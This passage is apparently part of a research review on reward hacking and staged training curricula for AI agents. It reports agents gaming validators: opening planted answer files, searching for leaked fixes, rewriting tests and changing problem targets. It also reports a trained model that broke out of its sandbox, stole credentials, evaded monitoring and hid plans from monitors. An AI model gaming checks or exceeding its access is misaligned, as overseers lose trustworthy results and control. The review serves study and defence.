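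These figures don't show how often an agent would exploit a weakness unasked. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, measured that by planting a folder with the reference solution and the tests in each of 89 tasks, as if someone had left it there by mistake. A program logged every access to the files, so nobody had to interpret the agent's behaviour. Five models with fixed weights attempted each task once under each of five instructions. The table gives the share of runs in which they opened the planted files:

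| Model | No warning | "Avoid exploits" | "There may be a leak" | "Don't open solutions or tests" | "Don't read this folder" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

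A general warning roughly halved the rate for four of the models, but Gemini 3.1 Pro opened the files more often with the warning. Specific instructions worked better, but developers can write them only for weaknesses they already know about. Even with a specific ban on reading the folder, GLM-5.2 reasoned in one run that running the scripts inside might still be allowed.

The rates could understate reward hacking, because an agent that exploited some other weakness counted as honest. They could also overstate it, because the log records only that an agent opened a file, and an agent that got no warning had no clear instruction to stay out of the folder. Roth and colleagues say a note in the folder told agents not to explore it, but the text they print only explains what the files are for. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read the tests and offered to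 redo the work without them.

Gui tested what agents do when the answer has been removed from their environment. Nine fixed models worked on 20 problems from three large software projects, Linux, FFmpeg and LLVM, with three runs per problem. Gui blocked the network, removed all later history from the projects, and let the agents read files but not change them. Nearly every model still searched for the answer on some problems. They looked for later versions in the project's history, then in its raw storage, and then across the whole disk. One agent, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, had to fix a timing fault in Linux. It guessed that it was in a benchmark and that the fix might still be in the project's storage. It searched there, tried the network, scanned the disk, and then went back to writing its own plan.

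MiniMax M3.1 Flash made such searches on nine of the last ten problems, while Kimi K2.7 Code did so on only one. Claude Opus 4.8 did so on only one of all 20 problems, which involved a faulty build configuration, and Gui considers it normal to inspect the installed packages in that case. Searches on other problems could also have been legitimate, since Gui's most serious category includes listing the system's libraries, which an engineer might do for good reasons. The counts are therefore better evidence of what agents look for than of how often they try to cheat.

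Both studies found more of this behaviour on harder problems, but they differ on when it starts. Gui's agents usually made an honest attempt first and searched once it stalled. In Roth and colleagues' runs with the general warning, half of the logged first accesses came in the first quarter of the run. One likely reason is that their folder was easy to see, so agents found it while first looking around.

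The Qwen team counted shortcuts in the rollouts of a model it was training on software repairs. The team had already removed later history from the projects and cut off network access for tasks that didn't need it.

| Behaviour | Share of rollouts | Pass rate of those rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| All rollouts | 100% | 60.0% |
| Fitting code to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Searching the project's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
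| Changing the scoring software | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Looking up the fix outside the project | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Changing the tests' expected results | 3.7% | 47.3% |
| Retrieving the solution itself | 4.3% | 72.3% |

Retrieving the solution was rare but had the highest pass rate, so it is the behaviour training is most likely to strengthen. Tampering had low pass rates, possibly because agents resort to it on problems they were already failing, so it may still help in some cases.

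### How training teaches the habit

Gui argues that models learn these searches in training environments that leak the answer. That study didn't vary the training, so it can't test the claim, but *Countdown-Code* did so on a small scale. The task is a number game in which the model has to combine given numbers into a target by arithmetic. It receives one file with the numbers, the target and a blank for the expression, and another with the test, and returns edited versions of both. Two programs then judge the result:

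*R*<sub>proxy</sub> = 1 if the returned test passes, otherwise 0

*R*<sub>true</sub> = 1 if the expression solves the original problem, otherwise 0

Training uses only *R*<sub>proxy</sub> and a small reward for correct formatting. A rollout counts as reward hacking if *R*<sub>proxy</sub> = 1 and *R*<sub>true</sub> = 0.

Khalifa and colleagues used GRPO to train eight models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on this game. Two learned to game the test, and the other six got better at the arithmetic. The researchers then tried adding a common step before GRPO, in which the models imitated 15,599 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini that had all passed the test. About 1.2% of these solutions, fewer than 200, had passed because o4-mini rewrote the test when it couldn't find an answer.

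The models rarely gamed the test after the imitation step alone. Several that had not gamed it before began to within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct eventually gamed the test in 96% of its rollouts, and its real success fell as the gaming increased. Llama-3.1-8B never started gaming the test regularly, and two smaller models stayed below 20%.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct also learned a particular method from the examples. It almost always replaced the test with one that accepts everything, as o4-mini had done. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to game the test without any examples, changed the problem instead. When it couldn't make 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10, it set the target to 175, which it could make.

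In another experiment, Khalifa and colleagues kept the number of examples at 2,000 and varied the share that were gamed. Models given 10% or 20% gamed examples began gaming earlier than those given 5%. Qwen2.5-3B also ended up gaming less often with 5%, in about 19% of rollouts. Llama-3.2-3B reached about 80% regardless of the share.

This matters to anyone who builds training data from an agent's own successes, as Chae and colleagues did with their web agents, because keeping every attempt that passed also keeps those that exploited the validator. However, the game is far simpler than a real software project and its exploits are easy to see, so the results don't show how quickly a model would learn to disguise a shortcut over hours of work.

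### Whether the habit spreads

A model that learns to game one validator can game others it has never seen. Khalifa and colleagues gave their trained models programming problems from HumanEval, a standard benchmark, with up to three tests visible and the rest hidden. GPT-5-nano then judged whether each solution that passed the visible tests had exploited them. The share judged to have done so rose from 4% before training to 41% after for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On harder problems from LeetCode, the trained models' rates were only 10–14%. The judge's labels agreed moderately to substantially with human labels, so small differences in these rates mean little, but the increases on HumanEval are large.

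Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had learned to rewrite the test in the number game, but on HumanEval it wrote answers for the visible inputs. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a general tendency to exploit weak checks.

In a much larger experiment published in August 2026, Anthropic trained a model the size of its Opus models on 80 environments that the company knew were exploitable. In simulated security tests, the trained model broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials, and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. One simulation was based on the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The trained model was also willing to tamper with its own reward, repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring, and gave advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. Before this training, the same model had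 made no unauthorised attacks. Anthropic's production models didn't show the behaviour in these tests either, according to Xataka.

The model behaved normally when nothing suggested it would be graded. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* says that it refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet. Telling it that the task would be graded and showing it the grader could make it do such things. Anthropic found no evidence that the model tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or seek reward beyond the current task.

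Anthropic chose the environments because they allowed reward hacking, and it regards the result as a plausible picture of a training run without its usual precautions. The result isn't an estimate of what happens in an ordinary run, and the attacks took place in simulations. Ordinary conversations and ungraded safety tests can miss reward hacking, so developers need to test the model on graded tasks with a tempting shortcut.

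One such test isn't enough, because a model's behaviour in one setting may not predict its behaviour in another. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) found this after planting four kinds of exploit in 21 games, and Roth and colleagues found the same on two other benchmarks. Four of their models gamed 78–100% of the tasks in ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the instructions, but at most 2% in EvilGenie. Of the four, GLM-5.2 opened the planted files most often but gamed the fewest tasks in ImpossibleBench.

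### Defences and their costs

Hidden tests stop an agent from fitting its code to particular inputs. Because the agent can't see the tests, the instructions have to state every requirement. If each failure message names the input that failed, the agent can learn the tests over many attempts, so the validator should draw new values for each attempt.

**Keeping the scoring files out of the agent's reach** takes little work. *ForgeTrain* freezes its gate scripts, and a validator in a separate container can ignore any tests the agent edited. This would have blocked both exploits in the number game if the validator had also kept its own copy of the problem.

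**Cleaning the environment** takes more work. For *MiMo-V2.6*, Xiaomi removed build records, leftover patches and compiled files from its coding tasks, cleaned the caches, deleted later project history and isolated the containers from the network. It had to keep the dependencies each project needs to rebuild offline. Liu and colleagues found that some tasks stopped working when they cut off the network for *Arctic-SWE*.

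**A second agent can then search for exploits before training starts.** Xiaomi gave its "hack agent" examples of known shortcuts and had it look for new ones. It found many that had not come up in earlier training and that the cleaning had missed. The developers closed these exploits and reran the agent until it found none that worked in any environment. By Xiaomi's own count, confirmed reward hacking stayed below 2% of rollouts during the final training run.

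That count includes only the cases that Xiaomi's reviewing model confirmed. Gui cites a 2026 post by the evaluation company Vals.ai titled *Two-Thirds of MiMo v2.6's Coding Tasks Leak the Answer*. The post may concern only the environments that Xiaomi released publicly, rather than all those it trained on. Still, an agent's failure to find an exploit is weak evidence that none exists, particularly if the model being trained later becomes more capable than the one that searched.

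Screening can also delay a whole training programme. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic was building environments faster than it could check them. Xataka reports that the company froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. Human reviewers had dismissed some genuine warnings as false alarms.

**Reviewing how the agent reached a pass** can catch shortcuts that leave no trace in the code. The Qwen team's monitor checks the agent's commands, network use, and file reads and edits against a list of suspicious patterns, and lowers the reward if it finds a match. A reviewing agent regularly searches recent rollouts for new shortcuts, and the team adds recurring ones to the list.

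The Qwen team compared training with and without the monitor on three sets of software repairs:

| Average over the three sets | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passes with no suspicious behaviour | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passes with suspicious behaviour | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| All passes | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The last row is the sum of the other two. A developer who looked only at the ordinary pass rate would have chosen the model without the monitor, although more than 40% of its passes involved suspicious behaviour.

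The comparison favours the monitor because the monitor also did the final scoring, so a shortcut missing from its list counted as a clean pass. Training against a monitor may also teach a model to avoid detection. Khalifa and colleagues describe earlier experiments at OpenAI in which a model trained this way kept gaming the tests but stopped revealing its plans in its written reasoning. A record of commands and opened files is probably harder to disguise than written reasoning, but the Qwen team's results don't establish that.

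Review also uses computing time. Grading took up 12.7% of the cost of Xiaomi's reinforcement learning, which came to $2.6 million for the larger of its two models. The grader looked for cheating and also ranked passing solutions by quality. When Xiaomi trained without it, the models increasingly hid errors, loosened input checks, and changed settings specifically for the evaluation, which are less obvious ways to game the validator.

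Khalifa and colleagues tested lowering the reward for a gamed pass. An honest pass earned 1, a gamed pass 1 − *p* and a failure 0, with *p* between 0.25 and 0.75. Larger penalties worked better and, unlike most of the alternatives, let real success keep improving. The penalties also reduced the spread of gaming to HumanEval, where the gaming rate for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 38% to 15%.

But a gamed pass still gets a higher reward than an honest failure, and GRPO compares rollouts within a group. Suppose *p* = 0.75, so a gamed pass gets 0.25, and a group of eight contains two gamed passes and six failures. The mean reward is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is 0.108, so each gamed pass has an advantage of 0.1875/0.108 = 1.73. Two honest passes and six failures would give each pass the same advantage, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the penalty. The penalty works only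 if the group contains enough honest passes. If the group has two honest passes, two gamed passes and four failures, the mean rises to 0.3125, and the gamed passes fall below it. On a hard stage, where honest passes are rare, it is safer to count a confirmed gamed pass as a failure, as Xiaomi does.

Prompts were a poor substitute for penalties in the same experiments. When Khalifa and colleagues told Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct during training not to modify the test, it gamed the validator less but also got worse at the task. A mild version of the instruction left real success at around 40%, and a strict one reduced it to zero. Removing the gamed examples before the imitation step worked best, with almost no gaming and real success of about 78%. This filtering requires a reliable check of the true answer, but only once for each example.

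**Inoculation prompting** aims to reduce gaming by permitting the exploit during training. Khalifa and colleagues added a few sentences to the training prompt telling the model that it could override the test and would then pass. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B overrode the test nearly every time. When the researchers removed the sentences for the final evaluation, the gaming almost disappeared.

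The likely explanation is that what a model learns under one prompt may not carry over to another, which is also why permanent hints were harmful in AutoScaffold. The drawback is that the model practises the exploit instead of the task. Real success dropped early in training and recovered only partly. Khalifa and colleagues demonstrated this in the number game, where they knew the exploit in advance and could describe it, which a developer can't do for an exploit that nobody has found yet.

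### Gamed passes in a staged curriculum

No study has followed a gamed pass through a staged curriculum, so the points below are reasoning from the results above.

When the stages are separate tasks, an agent that games a validator advances without the skill the stage was meant to teach. The next stage is then too hard for it, so it may fail every rollout or look for another shortcut, as agents tend to do on hard problems. When the stages build one program, faulty code that passes by gaming the validator does the same damage as faulty code that passes by accident.

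Rerunning old checks at later stages can expose a gamed pass, but only if the test or its environment has changed since the first run. A store that returns "blue" for "colour" without saving anything will pass the same test again, but it will fail when the validator uses new names and values. A store that passed because the agent altered the restart script will fail once the validator uses its own script in a new container. It makes sense to run these checks before the gate opens and repeat them at every later stage in case the first round missed something.

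A copied solution is harder to detect because the code is correct and will pass any fair test. Copying may be acceptable if the developer only wants a working store, but to train the model, the developer needs to give it a similar task whose solution isn't available, such as recovering a different kind of file after a crash.

Dividing a task could make gaming less attractive to begin with. If a rollout passes honestly with probability *p* and by a shortcut with probability *h*, the gamed share of all passes is

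*h*/(*p* + *h*)

In the earlier four-part task, an agent completed the whole task in 0.81% of attempts and a single part in 30%. If it finds a shortcut in another 2% of attempts, gamed passes make up 71% of the passes on the whole task but only 6% on a single part. Training on the parts would then mostly reward real solutions. This assumes shortcuts are equally easy to find in both cases, which may not be true.

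More stages also mean more validators to exploit. If each validator has a 22% chance of having a weak point, as in the audit of command-line tasks, and the chances are independent, a four-stage curriculum has a 1 − 0.78<sup>4</sup> ≈ 63% chance of containing at least one. The hack agent should therefore attack every stage and each transition between stages. A working folder can accidentally contain files from a later stage, and the validator may still use a practice script from an earlier one.

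If a developer discovers a gamed pass after the agent has advanced, they should restore earlier code and weights and also delete the gamed rollouts from any skill library or collection of examples, because a small number of such rollouts started the habit of gaming in *Countdown-Code*. If the training prompt permits an exploit, the gate should count only rollouts generated without that permission, since nearly all rollouts with it may be gamed.

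## Staged curricula compared with unstructured exposure

An agent that passes the final task after a staged curriculum might have done just as well after the same amount of practice on a random mixture of tasks. A developer can check this by training a second agent on the mixture and comparing the two. Studies that made this comparison have had conflicting results. In one controlled study, the mixture beat an easy-to-hard schedule by about 4 to 6 percentage points, while in another the staged agent did better at every level of difficulty. The two studies used different kinds of curriculum and different standards for a fair comparison.

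### What has to be equal

Both agents should start from the same model, draw on the same tasks, use the same amount of computing and take the same final test. Computing is the hardest of these to equalise, because easy tasks usually need less of it. In *CrossEnv*, Yu, Lan and colleagues (2026) trained agents to use tools in simulated services such as flight booking and restaurant reservations. The reference solutions averaged 4.8 turns for tasks with two services and 12.7 for tasks with three or more services from different lines of business. If two agents get the same number of rollouts, the one that practises more on short tasks uses less computing time, whereas if they get the same number of GPU-hours (hours of work by graphics processors), it completes more rollouts.

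The number of training examples is a poor substitute for either measure. Yu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 2,954 examples. On three of four benchmarks, it beat a model of the same size trained with another method on 11,572 examples. But a developer can run one example many times, and Yu and colleagues caution that their result doesn't establish an equal saving in computing.

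Measuring task difficulty also takes computing time. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, trained models on mathematics in three rounds. Before each round, the model attempted every training problem up to 256 times with each of three random seeds, which comes to as many as 1.5 million attempts per round for a pool of 1,948 problems. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't need this measurement, and Cai and colleagues don't report giving the ordinary runs extra training to make up for the difference in computing time.

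The choice of final test can decide whether a staged curriculum or unstructured exposure does better. A test of only the hardest tasks favours the staged agent, which has just practised them, while a test across all levels favours the agent that practised every level throughout training.

### Four changes at once

A staged curriculum can differ from practice on the full task in four ways. It adds easier material, such as single parts of a program, and puts that material in order. It may also adapt to the learner, for example by giving more practice where the agent is improving, and it may have a gate. Every gate adapts to the learner, but a system can also adapt while leaving all tasks open.

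Each change needs its own comparison:

| Change | Two training runs that differ only in this |
|---|---|
| Easier material | The full task alone, and parts of it in random order |
| Order | The same parts in random order, and from easy to hard |
| Adaptation | Stages that end at preset times, and stages whose timing depends on the agent's progress |
| Gate | An agent that moves on whatever its results, and one that has to pass first |

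Many reported gains come from several of these changes together. DHRCL is an exception, since it tested preset and progress-based timing separately, but its stages changed the reward rather than the tasks.

### Easier material without any order

A researcher can isolate the effect of the training material by giving each model one fixed mixture throughout training. In *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this with a very small language model of 107 million parameters, trained from scratch on made-up stories in which objects change hands, break and get repaired. A typical question asks who owns an object at the end. Other questions ask for an event that the story leaves out or concern family relations.

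The stories vary in how many events affect the object in question, from 1 to 10, and in how much distracting material they contain, with six levels that each add more people and objects. Of the 60 resulting combinations, the model's first training covered only the eight easiest. Zhu and colleagues then trained copies of the model with GRPO on 15 mixtures, each with 220,000 tasks, and tested them across the whole range. An answer counted as correct only if the reasoning steps were right too.

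Mixtures of medium-difficulty tasks generally gave larger gains than mixtures of the easiest or hardest tasks. One mixture included both long chains of events and heavy distraction, though not in the same story. It did 5.5 percentage points better than a mixture that varied only the distraction and 7.2 points better than one that varied only the length. None of these runs had stages, so the differences come entirely from the choice of tasks.

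Leaving out the easy tasks also did harm. One mixture contained everything except the eight combinations from the first training. On questions about a missing event in those easy stories, the share the model could solve within 128 attempts fell 17.9 percentage points below its level before reinforcement learning. The loss is large, but it was measured on one type of question and only 240 test items.

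Easy tasks alone are also not enough. Yu and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-8B from the same starting point, one on tasks with a single service and the other on tasks with several. On Claw-Eval, a benchmark of general assistant work, the single-service agent scored 15.4% and the multi-service agent scored 20.0%. In a separate analysis of tasks with joint goals, the single-service agent never met all the requirements together, while the multi-service agent did so in 8.3% of cases. An agent that had practised saving values and serving clients only separately might likewise struggle to write a key-value store that does both.

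### A fixed order against a mixture

Zhu and colleagues also compared the same tasks in different orders. The mixed schedule drew on all six levels of distraction throughout. A three-block schedule used levels 1 and 2, then 3 and 4, then 5 and 6, and a six-block schedule used one level at a time. They built similar schedules for chain length. Every schedule had 220,000 tasks in total.

The mixture won each time. The table shows how far the three-block schedules fell behind it in single-attempt accuracy.

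| Order of the three blocks | Blocks by distraction | Blocks by length |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to hard | 3.7 points behind | 6.1 points behind |
| Hard to easy | 2.0 points behind | 4.3 points behind |

With 128 attempts per question, the easy-to-hard schedules were still 3.2 and 6.8 points behind the mixture, so the mixture's lead didn't come only from making the model more consistent on questions it could already solve. The six-block schedule did worse than the three-block one.

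Zhu and colleagues attribute the losses to switching between blocks. Training on a new block can overwrite what the model learned from the previous one, and the model spends part of its budget adjusting to the new tasks. Their other results fit this explanation. Models kept more of their ability on hard tasks when training ended with hard tasks, and the same was true of easy tasks. When 20% of the training tasks came from earlier blocks, the model did better on the easier levels, but the effects on the harder levels were less consistent.

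This is the cleanest test of order among the studies compared here, but each schedule had only one training run. The 95% intervals for the two easy-to-hard losses are narrow, at 3.3–4.0 and 5.7–6.5 points, but they cover only the choice of test questions. A second run with another random seed might have given a different gap. Zhu and colleagues warn against treating differences of a few points as a firm ranking, so the apparent lead of hard-to-easy over easy-to-hard, just under 2 points, is no reason to start with hard tasks. They didn't repeat the comparison with larger models. The tasks also involved no code or repeated actions, and the model didn't have to pass a gate between blocks.

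### Stages against a mixture at equal cost

*CrossEnv* reached the opposite result with agents that take many steps. Both agents started from the same copy of Qwen3-8B, which had already imitated 800 solutions to single-service tasks. They then trained on the same three pools:

| Pool | Tasks | Services in each task | Average turns in the reference solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 579 | Two, in one line of business | 4.8 |
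| 2 | 620 | Three or more, in one line of business | 8.7 |
| 3 | 600 | Three or more, across several lines of business | 12.7 |

The staged agent worked through the pools in order, while every batch for the mixed agent contained eight tasks from each pool. Yu and colleagues trained the staged agent for 243 GPU-hours and the mixed agent for 239, then tested both on the same 180 tasks. At every level, the staged agent met all of a task's requirements more often than the mixed agent did.

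Yu and colleagues state that this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of order. The staged agent's batches had 128 rollouts, while the mixed agent's had 192. The runs also divided the work among processors differently and used different settings for the reference copy of the model. The staged agent's optimizer, the part of the training program that keeps a running record of recent changes to the weights, also restarted at every new stage.

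The staged agent also completed more rollouts in the same time. Yu and colleagues suggest that this was because its early tasks were short. But if both agents had divided their rollouts equally among the pools, they would have taken about the same total number of turns in any order, judging by the reference lengths. The staged agent must therefore have spent a larger share of its rollouts on short tasks, or its settings must have used the hardware more efficiently. An agent trained on an unstaged mixture with more short tasks might have completed just as many rollouts.

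The agent's progress also shows how a gate could have backfired. During the second pool, the agent used more of the tools that the tasks required but passed fewer checks of the final result. It passed more of these checks once it moved on to the third pool. Yu and colleagues describe no pass rate that the agent had to reach before advancing. A gate based on the final checks might have kept the agent on the second pool, away from the harder tasks that preceded its improvement.

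### Choosing tasks by what the model can solve

Cai and colleagues adapted the material to each model. They sorted the training problems by the number of attempts the model needed to get its first correct answer: one, 2–8, 9–32, 33–256, or more than 256. A teacher model then wrote solutions to 20 to 43 problems near the limit of what the model could solve. The model imitated these solutions and trained with GRPO on problems from a chosen range of difficulty. The researchers repeated the measurement at the start of the next round.

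Five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters were scored on how many test problems each could solve at least once in 256 attempts. After training with the method, their average score was 10.3 points higher than after ordinary reinforcement learning and 9.8 points higher than before either kind of training. Ordinary reinforcement learning left the average 0.5 points below where it started, which suggests that it mostly made the models more reliable on problems they could already solve.

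The gain is evidence for the method as a whole, but only weak evidence that the curriculum helped. The staged runs used solutions from a teacher and the ordinary runs didn't, and no experiment kept the stages while removing those solutions. The order of difficulty also varied between models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained first on problems it couldn't solve in 256 attempts, then added slightly easier ones, and used the full range only in the last round. Its problems became easier on average, yet it scored 10 points higher than with ordinary training on each of two tests from AIME, a US mathematics competition. Qwen3-8B trained on the same range of difficulty throughout, and ordinary training did slightly better on two of the three tests.

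The average also gives a lot of weight to a few problems. Each AIME test counts as much as MATH500 but has 30 problems instead of 500, so solving one more raises its score by 3.3 points. On MATH500 alone, the lead over ordinary training was 32.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B, whose score collapsed under ordinary training. For the other four models, the difference ranged from −1.6 to 3.5 points.

Across all five models, the curriculum made 226 of 538 previously unsolved test problems solvable within 256 attempts, but it also made 38 previously solvable ones unsolvable within that limit. The single-attempt scores are less certain. For Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500, the paper reports 63.9% in its main results but 46.1% in its detailed results, where 63.9% is the score for two attempts.

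Gu, Light and colleagues (2026), in *ACTOR-CURATOR*, adapt the material without any stages. A second neural network, the curator, chooses each batch of problems for the language model. After each change to the weights, the system estimates how much the model has improved on every problem it just practised. For *n* rollouts *y*<sub>i</sub> of one problem, the estimate is

*Â* = (1/*n*) Σ<sub>i</sub> (π<sub>new</sub>(*y*<sub>i</sub>)/π<sub>old</sub>(*y*<sub>i</sub>)) *A*<sub>i</sub>

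π<sub>old</sub> and π<sub>new</sub> are the probabilities of the rollout before and after the change, and *A*<sub>i</sub> is its reward minus the average reward. Suppose two of eight rollouts pass. Each pass has *A* = 0.75 and each failure has *A* = −0.25. If the passes become 1.2 times as likely and the failures 0.933 times as likely, the estimate is

(2 × 1.2 × 0.75 − 6 × 0.933 × 0.25)/8 ≈ 0.05

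This matches a rise in the pass rate from 25% to 30%. A group of all passes or all failures gives a value of zero, as in GRPO.

The curator then gives more weight to problems with high estimates. It corrects for how often it has chosen each problem, so that frequent choices don't dominate just because they have more data. It learns from the content of the problems, so it can also produce estimates for problems the model hasn't tried. Because it chooses problems by probability, one that looks useless now can return later, when the model is stronger.

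Gu and colleagues report that choosing problems adaptively consistently beat choosing them at random on logic puzzles and mathematics. Their largest gains over the best competing method were 28.6% on AIME 2024 and 30.5% on ARC-1D, a set of pattern puzzles. These gains are relative, so on a 30-problem test, solving nine problems instead of seven is a gain of 28.6%. The best competing method may have been adaptive too, so these figures can't be read as the advantage over random choice. The results support adapting the choice of problems, but they don't show that a developer should lock later tasks until an agent passes earlier ones.

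### Why the results differ

All four studies trained a language model's weights.

| Study | What they trained | What they compared | What they kept equal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | A 107-million-parameter model, on questions about stories | A mixture with blocks from easy to hard and from hard to easy | Starting model, tasks, number of tasks, test | The mixture won by 2.0–6.1 points |
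| Yu and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, on tool use | A mixture with three stages | Starting model, task pools, test; GPU-hours to within 2% | The stages won at every level |
| Cai and colleagues | Five models with 7–8 billion parameters, on mathematics | Ordinary training with three adaptive rounds and a teacher's solutions | Starting models and tests | The adaptive rounds won by 10.3 points at 256 attempts |
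| Gu and colleagues | Language models, on puzzles and mathematics | Random choice and other methods with a learned curator | Training algorithm | The curator won |

The first two studies measured their training budgets differently, which may explain why their results appear to conflict. Zhu and colleagues counted tasks, so a schedule gained nothing from starting with tasks that needed little compute. Yu and colleagues counted GPU-hours, so the staged agent could practice more. The results could both be correct if an agent in a staged curriculum learns less per task but completes more rollouts per GPU-hour.

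The model's starting ability probably matters too. The strongest argument for stages is that a model learns nothing from a group of rollouts that all fail. Zhu and colleagues' model often avoided this problem from the start. It already solved 42% of the questions about owners and conditions in one combination outside its first training, with five events and some distraction. At that rate, a group of six independent rollouts contains both passes and failures 96% of the time, which leaves little of the problem for easier tasks to fix. An agent that almost never completes the full task has much more to gain from practising parts of it.

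An unstructured mixture also includes easy tasks from the beginning, so the agent can learn from them while its attempts at the hard ones still fail. Staging the tasks saves the compute that those failed attempts would use, but the agent may forget early material while it works on later stages. Which effect is larger depends on how much compute the hard tasks take and how quickly the model forgets.

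Small models may forget more. In *CrossEnv*, the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters kept improving on longer tasks through the stages, while the 1.7-billion-parameter model got worse on them late in training. In *Arctic-SWE*, a 4-billion-parameter model lost skills that a 9-billion-parameter model kept. This could help explain why stages hurt a model with 107 million parameters, but nobody has compared mixed and staged training across model sizes with everything else equal.

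Other positive results may also depend on the amount of training. Zhu and colleagues note that the total amount of training was not fixed in three recent studies where curricula for language models beat random or unscheduled training. They add that the theorem on staged training by Bu and colleagues assumes that each stage gets as much training as it needs.

The gate is the least tested of the four changes. None of the studies in the table added or removed a gate without changing anything else, and none trained an agent to build software. Two earlier results come closer, but the Craftax runs with and without locked skills used a small neural network, and removing the stages from Bouzenia and colleagues' agent also removed its separate instructions.

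### An experiment with the key-value store

A developer could separate most of these effects with four groups of training runs. The model could memorise a single store, so a program could generate 50 variants with different commands, value types, size limits and rules for simultaneous writes. The developer would use 40 for training and ten for the final test. Each variant needs a reference solution and a validator for every stage.

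Stage 3 normally builds on the agent's own code from stage 2, so an agent couldn't attempt the stages in random order. To allow random order, every practice rollout at stages 2 to 4 should start from the reference solution to the previous stage. A stage 3 rollout then tests whether the agent can add crash recovery to a working store.

| Group | What the agent practises | When it changes stage |
|---|---|---|
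| Full task | The whole store from an empty folder, with all the instructions at once | Never |
| Shuffled stages | Single stages in random order, with a quarter of the GPU-hours for each | From one task to the next |
| Ordered stages, no gate | Stages 1 to 4 | After each quarter of the GPU-hours |
| Ordered stages with a gate | Stages 1 to 4 | After at least 15 passes out of 20 in three tests running |

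All the runs should use the same starting model, algorithm, batch size, sampling settings and total GPU-hours. The validators should return only pass or fail, and no group should get hints. Any extra rollouts for the gate's tests count towards the GPU-hour total. If the gate never opens, the agent stays on its current stage until the GPU-hours run out. The developer should keep such runs in the results, because getting stuck is one of the drawbacks of a gate.

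Before starting, the developer should have the untrained model attempt the full task about 150 times. A model with a true pass rate of 2% has about a 95% chance of passing at least once. If no attempt passes, the first group will have almost nothing to learn from, and the developer can largely predict that it will lose. In that case, a stronger model or a simpler store would give a more useful comparison.

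The main measure could be the share of the ten unseen stores that the agent builds completely in one attempt from an empty folder, averaged over eight attempts per store. This test resembles the full-task group's training, so the developer should also test each agent on the four stages in sequence, carrying its own code forward, and decide in advance which test is the main one.

Four other measures would help to explain the result:

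- the pass rate on each stage at the end of training, which shows whether the agent has forgotten stage 1
- the GPU-hours needed to reach a chosen score, such as 50%
- the share of rollout groups that contain both passes and failures
- the share of passes that a second, stricter validator rejects

Each group needs several runs with different random seeds. If *s* is the standard deviation of the final score between runs of the same group, the 95% interval for the difference between two groups with *n* runs each is roughly the measured difference plus or minus

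*t* × *s* × √(2/*n*)

where *t* comes from a standard statistical table and depends on *n*. With *s* = 3 points, the margins are:

| Runs per group | Margin |
|---|---|
| 3 | ±6.8 points |
| 5 | ±4.4 points |
| 10 | ±2.8 points |

Five runs per group, or 20 in total, are a reasonable minimum, but the experiment would still miss a true difference of 4.4 points about half the time. Zhu and colleagues measured gaps of 2.0 to 6.1 points, so a developer who wants to detect effects of that size should plan for ten runs per group, unless a pilot shows that the scores vary less.

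If agents trained on the shuffled stages outperform those trained on the full task, practising on parts helped. If the ordered stages produce better agents than the shuffled ones, order helped. If adding a gate to the ordered stages improves results, the gate helped, though perhaps only by changing how long the agent spent on each stage. For example, the gated runs might have spent half their time on crash recovery. To test whether stage length explains the gain, the developer could train five more agents without a gate, giving each the stage lengths from a different gated run. If these agents do as well as the gated ones, a fixed schedule with more time for crash recovery is enough.

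A version without training would take less compute. A model with fixed weights would build the store in one of three ways: from a single set of instructions, in stages where it moves on after a failure whether or not it has fixed the fault, or in stages where it must fix the fault first. Each stage builds on the agent's own code, so there is no group with shuffled stages. All three groups would get the same compute limit and the same kind of failure messages. With 100 attempts per group and success rates near 50%, the margin of error on the difference between two groups would be about ±14 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a large effect. Comparing the groups would show how much it helps to report the inherited errors that agents in *FeatureArc* seldom noticed, and to hold the agent back until it has repaired them.
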